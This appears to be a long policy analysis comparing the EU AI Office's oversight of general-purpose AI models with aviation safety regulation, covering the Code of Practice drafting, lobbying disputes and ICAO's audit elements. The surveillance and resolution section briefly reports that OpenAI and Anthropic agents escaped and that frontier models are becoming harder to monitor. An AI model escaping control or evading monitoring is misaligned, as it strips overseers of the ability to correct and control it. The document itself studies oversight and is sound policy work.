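The third draft dropped key performance indicators (numerical measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments) and made the reporting commitments more precise instead. An indicator might have been the share of required tests a company finished before release, which an official could check in minutes. But companies can meet a numerical target without achieving its purpose. Boeing, for instance, counted the employees who had completed SMS training without measuring whether they understood it. Detailed reports are better evidence, but officials need much more time to assess them, and the AI Office is short of technical staff.

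The Code also lost much of its protection for whistleblowers. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) notes that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, while the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. The final text seems to do slightly more. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists telling staff about the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who go to the authorities as examples of a healthy risk culture. The change still matters for oversight because employees are one of the Office's few sources of information that management does not control.

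The chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the systemic risks that companies had to assess to a list of risks for possible consideration. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording. The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but the chairs may also have had a legal reason. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too.

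### The dispute over privileged access

In an investigation published in April 2025, the campaign groups found that 15 US companies, nearly half of those invited, were on the list for the provider workshops. Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves in meetings, and sources said they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were possible.

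Towards the end of the drafting, leading US companies also had exclusive access to the latest version of the text, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim of equal access through the same channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of separate workshops for providers. In March, before the investigation came out, the chairs had said that the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests, and that they tried to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.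 They openly listed the provider workshops as part of that process.

Separate meetings with providers were reasonable because drafters needed to know which tests a company could run, and engineers are unlikely to explain their security problems to hundreds of strangers. Withholding the minutes from the other participants was harder to justify, since a short record of the companies' requests, with trade secrets removed, would have let them respond.

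The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner, and the other two, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, also had ties to large technology companies. Euronews (2025) covered a complaint about this to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

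In February 2026, the Ombudswoman also opened an inquiry into the Code's content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). A member of the European Parliament had complained that the Code exempts companies from keeping some energy-use information that the AI Act requires.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Since the Code was published, the main forum for discussing it has been the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 2 February 2026 and chairs. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members discuss how to apply the Code and may comment on draft guidance, although the Office must still hold its public consultations. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year and had met four times by 17 July.

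The Office publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members, registers its meetings, and releases high-level summaries of them, subject to confidentiality. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarizes the July meeting and gives an idea of how much outsiders can learn. Members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further with its own models if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe one. OpenAI added such a clause to its public policy in 2025. The Office told members that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

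This interpretation of the Code matters because such a clause could loosen a Framework just when competition is most intense. But the summary omits what counts as exceptional, which safeguards would be appropriate and whether any company disagreed. If the Office intends to apply this interpretation, it should publish it as guidance so that non-signatories and the public can read it too.

### Meta, xAI and the treatment of non-signatories

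Signing the Code was voluntary, and Meta objected to it before it was finished. In a lobbying paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The drafters made many changes, but Meta still refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected most strongly to the copyright provisions.

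xAI's choice cost the AI Office little on safety, because the company accepted the chapter on systemic risk. Meta's refusal is more serious. It leaves the Office without an agreed set of commitments against which to check a large developer.

The Commission can't punish a company for not signing the Code, but it has said that it will treat non-signatories differently. Its *General FAQ* suggests that they carry out a gap analysis and says that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission promised to assume that signatories were acting in good faith if they had not fully implemented the Code immediately after signing.

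It is hard to tell whether this difference exists in practice. The Commission did not name the companies that received its August 2026 requests, so outsiders can't see whether Meta got more questions than Google. The first companies reported to face formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories. Signing evidently does not protect a company after a serious incident, nor should it. But if non-signatories never face noticeably closer scrutiny, other companies will have less reason to remain signatories.

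### The two partnerships compared

| | US aviation | AI under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Airlines, with a pooled collection at MITRE | Each developer, apart from what it sends to the AI Office |
| Who writes the binding rule | The FAA, after advice and public comment | EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act, and independent experts wrote the voluntary detail |
| Who can walk away | Any company can leave CAST or ASIAS, but not the SMS rule | Any signatory can leave the Code at any time, but not the AI Act |
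| What the public can see | Accident reports, CAST's measures and its overall risk figures, but not each airline's data | The Code, the Taskforce's members and brief meeting summaries, with summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports only in limited cases |

The right to leave matters more in AI than in aviation. An airline that left CAST would still have to follow aviation's detailed regulations, while a developer that left the Code would face only Article 55's few general duties on systemic risk. Signatories also have to sign each new version of the Code separately, so a company could refuse a stricter one. This gives developers leverage over every revision. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

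The Commission could approve the Code through an implementing act, but this would not obviously require a company like Meta to follow it. To remove companies' leverage, lawmakers would have to put the most important commitments into binding rules, as the FAA did with safety management systems after years of voluntary programmes.

AI has no real equivalent of ASIAS for sharing data. Suppose criminals try the same trick on five developers' models, and each company notices four attempts and dismisses them as noise. Someone who could see all 20 would probably recognise a campaign. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share some information about threats and vulnerabilities, but neither the AI Office nor the public has a role in that arrangement comparable to the FAA's in ASIAS.

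The Taskforce is a poor place to collect such data. Its chair can investigate the members, and the Commission can fine them, so a developer that described a near miss there would be disclosing it to its regulator as well as its competitors. An independent organisation could hold the data instead, as MITRE does, and give the Office only combined results. The Commission would have to promise not to use voluntary reports as evidence for fines, except where a company had acted deliberately or recklessly. The arrangement would not cover serious incidents, because providers already have a legal duty to report them.

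## The AI Office measured against ICAO's eight critical elements

ICAO also audits aviation regulators, testing each state's oversight against the same eight critical elements, which range from the state's laws to its record of getting safety problems fixed. Nobody has audited the AI Office this way, but the elements are a fairly complete checklist of what a safety regulator needs.

### The State Safety Programme

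The eight elements are the foundation of the State Safety Programme (SSP) that Annex 19 requires of every state. An SSP's four components resemble those of an airline's SMS: policy, objectives and resources; risk management; assurance; and promotion. The main difference is that the state manages hazards that affect its whole aviation system.

Suppose pilots at three airlines report losing their satellite navigation signal near the same border. Each airline gets only two or three reports a month and treats them as faults in its own equipment. The law requires the airlines to pass the reports to the state, whose analysts combine them and realise that somebody on the ground is jamming the signal. The regulator warns every airline and asks air traffic control to keep an older radio beacon in service. It also tells its inspectors to check how each airline's SMS deals with losing the signal.

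Until November 2026, a state also had to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system as a whole. This did not allow any airline a certain number of accidents. A state could express the level through indicators and targets, such as no more than four runway excursions (aircraft running off a runway) per million flights.

Such targets are hard to interpret in a small country. At 500,000 flights a year, this target allows two excursions. Even if the true risk matches the target, three or more will occur by chance in about one year in three.

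ICAO replaced the requirement because states had struggled to establish an acceptable level. Each state now chooses indicators, adds qualitative evidence as needed, and sets targets where appropriate. National law may still require a defined level. For example, the UK's version of the EU's basic aviation law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), requires the SSP to specify the safety performance UK aviation must achieve.

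*The European Aviation Safety Programme* (2022), the EU's equivalent of an SSP, describes the rules, activities and processes for managing aviation safety across the EU. The Commission does not appear to have published anything comparable for AI. The AI Act and the Code set duties for individual providers, but the public has no indicators of whether the systemic risk from all the models on the market is rising or falling. One useful indicator might be the share of released models whose safeguards independent testers can defeat within a week.

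### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme has covered 187 of the organization's 193 member states since 1999. Auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one of the eight critical elements and one of eight subject areas, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation.

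An auditor might ask whether a state plans its airline inspections, then request the plan, the completed reports and the reasons for any missed inspections. If the evidence is insufficient, ICAO records a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". To change that mark, the state must correct every deficiency in the finding and ICAO must verify the evidence. ICAO verifies evidence without a visit only for questions that documents can settle, mainly those on laws, regulations, policies and procedures.

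The overall score is called effective implementation:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state because it has no aircraft manufacturers. If 510 of the other 750 answers are satisfactory, the state scores 68%. If it then corrects the deficiencies that made 45 answers unsatisfactory, and ICAO verifies the corrections, the score rises to 555 ÷ 750, or 74%.

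Every question counts equally, so fixing a gap in regulations raises a state's score as much as fixing a gap in inspections. ICAO therefore also calculates one score for the questions that matter most to operational safety and another for the last three elements, which cover certification, surveillance and the resolution of problems.

The global average was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO, up from about 62% in 2014. Individual scores change much more. In repeat audits over the past decade, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% after an ICAO mission in April 2026. That mission was a validation visit, in which ICAO checks a state's corrections to earlier findings without repeating the whole audit.

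States are correcting problems more slowly than ICAO is finding them. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 2,862 new findings and 985 closed findings in 2025.

It is hard to tell how much the audits have improved safety. ICAO points out that fatal accidents since 1999 have stayed well below a projection based on the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. But it also credits technology and other measures, and it has no comparison group of unaudited states. The audit score measures a state's capacity for oversight, and a high score does not rule out failures like the FAA's at Boeing.

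Since 1 August 2026, the audits have included new questions on how states accept and oversee safety management systems. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish formal processes from those people apply in practice. This way of auditing a regulator's oversight of such systems is only a few months old, even in aviation.

### What follows from a bad result

ICAO can't fine a state or ground its airlines, so it relies largely on publicity and the reactions of other states. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that all member states had agreed to publish their audit results, but that each could choose between a one-page chart and the full report. Today anyone can look up a state's scores by subject area in ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*.

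The most serious result is a significant safety concern, which ICAO declares when a state lets a company keep using an authorisation despite the company not meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a state might renew an airline's certificate knowing that the airline has no qualified maintenance staff. ICAO publishes the concern and gives its detailed findings to all member states. Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services in 2026, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

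Other regulators can then restrict the state's airlines. The FAA separately assesses countries whose airlines serve the United States, and puts a country in category 2 if it decides that the country's aviation authority does not meet ICAO standards. Airlines from that country can generally continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023.

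The EU air safety list names airlines that the EU bans or restricts. If the Commission considers a state's oversight inadequate, it can list every airline that the state has certified. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and removed the last of them from the list in 2018.

Neither measure follows automatically from an ICAO score, but a low score can have political consequences at home. Q Costa Rica (2026) reports that a score of 61.7% led the deputy director of Costa Rica's aviation authority to resign.

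These restrictions give airlines a reason to want a competent regulator, because airlines lose routes if their own government's oversight is poor. AI developers have no such reason, since a developer would lose no customers if the AI Office were weak and might save money. Pressure on the Office to improve therefore has to come from politicians, the press and the public, who know much less about its work than an airline knows about its regulator.

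### The elements applied to the AI Office

The table compares states' average scores at the end of 2024 with a judgement about the AI Office in early December 2026. The averages show where aviation regulators usually struggle, but they can't be converted into a score for the Office.

| Critical element | Average for states | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | 78% | Partly met |
| 2. Specific regulations | 75% | Partly met |
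| 3. Institution and functions | 73% | Partly met |
| 4. Qualified staff | 63% | Partly met |
| 5. Technical guidance | 72% | Partly met |
| 6. Certification and approval | 74% | Missing |
| 7. Surveillance | 63% | Partly met |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 57% | Partly met |

These verdicts are based on public evidence, and an auditor with access to the Office's internal files might change some of them. The "partly met" rating also covers a wide range. The Office is much closer to meeting the element on legislation than the one on resolving problems.

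### Legislation, regulations and the institution

ICAO's element on primary legislation requires the law to let an authority oversee companies and enforce the rules, and to give its staff access to operations, facilities, personnel and records. The AI Act sets binding duties and allows the Commission to demand information, test models, restrict them and impose fines. But officials checking compliance with the duties on models can't enter a developer's premises or make its employees answer questions, and their powers over unreleased models are doubtful. An aviation law with the same gap would fail the access requirement, so the AI Act only partly meets this element.

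Specific regulations turn the law into detailed requirements. ICAO uses "regulations" broadly to include policies and instructions. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 is binding, but it covers how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines. Details on how a provider should assess and reduce systemic risk are in the voluntary Code, which Meta has not signed, so this element is also partly met.

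The third element requires an authority with stated functions, enough qualified people and money, and guidance on conflicts of interest. A state must now use a method to work out how many staff it needs, which was only a recommendation before Amendment 2. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the Office, which the Commission established in January 2024, as the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU. EU staff rules cover conflicts of interest. The AI safety unit can probably manage its routine work only if little goes wrong, and the Commission does not appear to have published a calculation of how many people the unit needs.

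The Office also has to promote AI. According to the OECD, it helps coordinate the EU's AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and manages an alliance to encourage the use of AI. A regulator that wants an industry to grow may hesitate to restrict it. The FAA had a similar conflict, and in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress rewrote the agency's mandate to put more weight on safety. The element is partly met, because the institution and its functions are clear but there are doubts about its staffing and independence.

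### Staff qualifications and guidance

ICAO's fourth element covers minimum qualifications, initial and recurrent training, and training records, while staff numbers fall under the third. The FAA can meet the fourth element with its requirements for flying hours and licences and its academy courses. Most people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, but the Commission does not appear to have published what an official must know before judging a test for dangerous capabilities, or how it trains new recruits. The element is partly met because, without a minimum standard, future staff may not be excellent even if the present staff are.

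Under the fifth element, an authority must give its own staff technical guidance and tools, and explain the regulations to the industry. Providers have the Commission's guidelines, its questions and answers, and a template for summarising training data. But companies have argued that the rules on modifying a model or classifying its systemic risk are hard to interpret, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

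The European Commission's October 2026 report on risk responsibilities gives more detailed guidance. It covers Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter, which also deals with risk culture and with resources such as staff, money, computing power and access to information. The report recommends what companies should do first and includes a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

An official could adapt that checklist into something like ICAO's protocol questions, for example by asking who monitors cyber risk and then requesting evidence that this person had enough computing power to repeat a disputed test. But the safety chapter has ten commitments, and the Commission does not appear to have published companion reports on the other nine. Reports on judging whether a risk is acceptable and on writing a Model Report would probably be more useful, because the Office has to make its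 hardest judgements in those two areas.

The Commission has also not published a handbook for its reviewers equivalent to the FAA's orders to inspectors. One might exist internally, but publishing most of it would help companies prepare and let outsiders check whether the Office follows it. The Office partly meets the guidance element, with better guidance for companies than for officials.

### Certification, surveillance and resolution

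The sixth element requires the authority to ensure that a company meets the requirements before the company may use a licence or certificate. By contrast, a provider can release a model without a decision from the AI Office. The OECD's description of the Office mentions "conformity assessments", but the AI Act does not require them for general-purpose models.

This element is missing because lawmakers chose not to require approval in the AI Act, and the Office can't close that gap alone. The element still applies, since ICAO uses "not applicable" when a state has no activity of the relevant kind, such as aircraft manufacturing, and providers do release models with systemic risk in the EU.

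Surveillance must be documented, planned and continuous, so that the authority checks companies before something goes wrong. The Office holds dialogues with providers and receives their reports, and it sent formal requests for information in August 2026. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

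That last question is a good example of proactive oversight, because it concerns a risk that could weaken many safeguards at once. But the Office has not published an inspection plan or a maximum interval between reviews, so it only partly meets the surveillance element.

The eighth element requires a documented process for dealing with safety issues, including enforcement, and a system for tracking each issue until the company has resolved it. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure for imposing a fine. For lesser problems, the Office has no published system of graded findings, deadlines and checks on corrections. The public can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed the weaknesses that let their agents escape. The Office partly meets this element because it has enforcement powers, but only just.

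States usually find this element the hardest too. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores for the first five elements rose by nearly ten points, while surveillance rose by less than five and resolution by two. A government can pass a law or write a manual largely on its own, but resolving a safety problem requires a company to change what it does and an inspector to check. The AI Office's guidance could likewise improve steadily while developers get little faster at correcting their mistakes.

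### Whether the test is fair without settled standards

Applying the elements to AI may be unfair because aviation has settled technical standards and AI does not. ICAO's protocol questions draw on 19 annexes of standards and many manuals. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the Code's safety chapter calls for "purposive interpretation" because AI is developing quickly. A regulator that wrote detailed rules too early to improve its score could lock companies into tests that soon became useless.

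This is a strong objection to judging the Office by the number or detail of its regulations. It also weakens the case for certification, since officials can't confidently certify a model as safe if experts disagree about how to measure safety. The "missing" verdict is accurate about the Office's powers, but it does not prove that the EU should copy aircraft certification.

Most of the other elements still apply without settled standards, because they concern how the regulator behaves. Without an agreed test for biological risk, the Office can still plan its reviews, train its staff, record each problem, check that the company has fixed it, and check whether the company followed its own Framework. Qualified staff matter even more when standards are unsettled, because staff have to use their judgement where no rule gives the answer.

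Aviation safety management is less settled than the objection implies. Annex 19 does not prescribe how an airline must score its risks, and ICAO dropped the requirement for an acceptable level of safety performance because states could not make it work. Auditors using ICAO's new SMS questions must judge whether a flexible system is working. Auditors of the AI Office could make similar judgements, although they would probably disagree with each other more often than they would about a missing licence.

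### Who checks the AI Office

The European Court of Auditors is one of several institutions that can examine parts of the AI Office's work. It can investigate how the Commission spends money and whether its programmes achieve their aims. Its 2024 report on the EU's AI policy concentrated on coordination and investment, but it has also examined the quality of technical supervision elsewhere. In 2023, it reported that the European Central Bank had not escalated its measures enough when banks' credit risk was high and persistent. The Court could ask similar questions about AI supervision, but it would need access to confidential Model Reports and specialists who understood model evaluations.

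The European Parliament can question commissioners, hold hearings and influence the budget. One member obtained the official figures on the Office's staff by asking a question. But members usually have to rely on the Commission's answers and can't check whether a reviewer understood a cyber test. The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration, such as conflicts of interest or unjustified secrecy, and its inquiries about the Code have mainly concerned problems like these.

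The EU's courts can examine a decision closely, but only once somebody challenges it, so they are better at correcting excessive enforcement than weak enforcement. A provider has good reason to challenge a fine, but not to complain that the Office was too lenient. Members of the public would usually struggle to sue over the Office's failure to act against a company, because EU law restricts who can bring such cases.

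Journalists and campaigners can request documents under the EU's access rules. One request on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, was for the names of the researchers and experts who contributed to the Code. The Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests or an investigation, so these requests are unlikely to produce many Model Reports.

The AI Act's advisory bodies know more about the technology. In November 2026, the Office briefed the Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. The forum represents companies, civil society and other interests. The AI Board and the Scientific Panel also follow the Office's activities closely. But these bodies advise and support the Office and have no mandate to audit it. Some of the panel's experts may help with the evaluations that an auditor would need to review.

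Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the Office's functioning, powers and resources by August 2028 and to report to Parliament and the member states. Since the Office is part of the Commission, this will be a self-assessment, much like the yearly reviews that signatories make of their own Frameworks.

No outside body therefore has a routine duty to test the AI Office's technical oversight as ICAO tests a state's, and no treaty gives any organisation that role for AI. The November open letter asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, but such a body would first need agreed expectations for AI regulators.

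ICAO's assessments of regional safety organisations, which work across several countries as the AI Office does, suggest a more modest approach. According to ICAO, the assessments are voluntary, the organisation pays for them, and the resulting score helps states decide whether to delegate work to it. The first assessment under the revised programme, which ICAO completed in October 2024 for an East African agency, covered only general criteria and airworthiness.

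The Commission could invite a similar review without changing the law. The Court of Auditors could lead it, with technical experts from outside the EU institutions who had no recent ties to developers. The team might choose three Model Reports at random and ask for the reviewer's notes on each, the questions the Office sent, the company's answers and proof of any corrections. They would find out within a day if a report received in March was still unopened in September. Judging whether a reviewer had missed a serious flaw could take several weeks, because the experts would have to study the report themselves.
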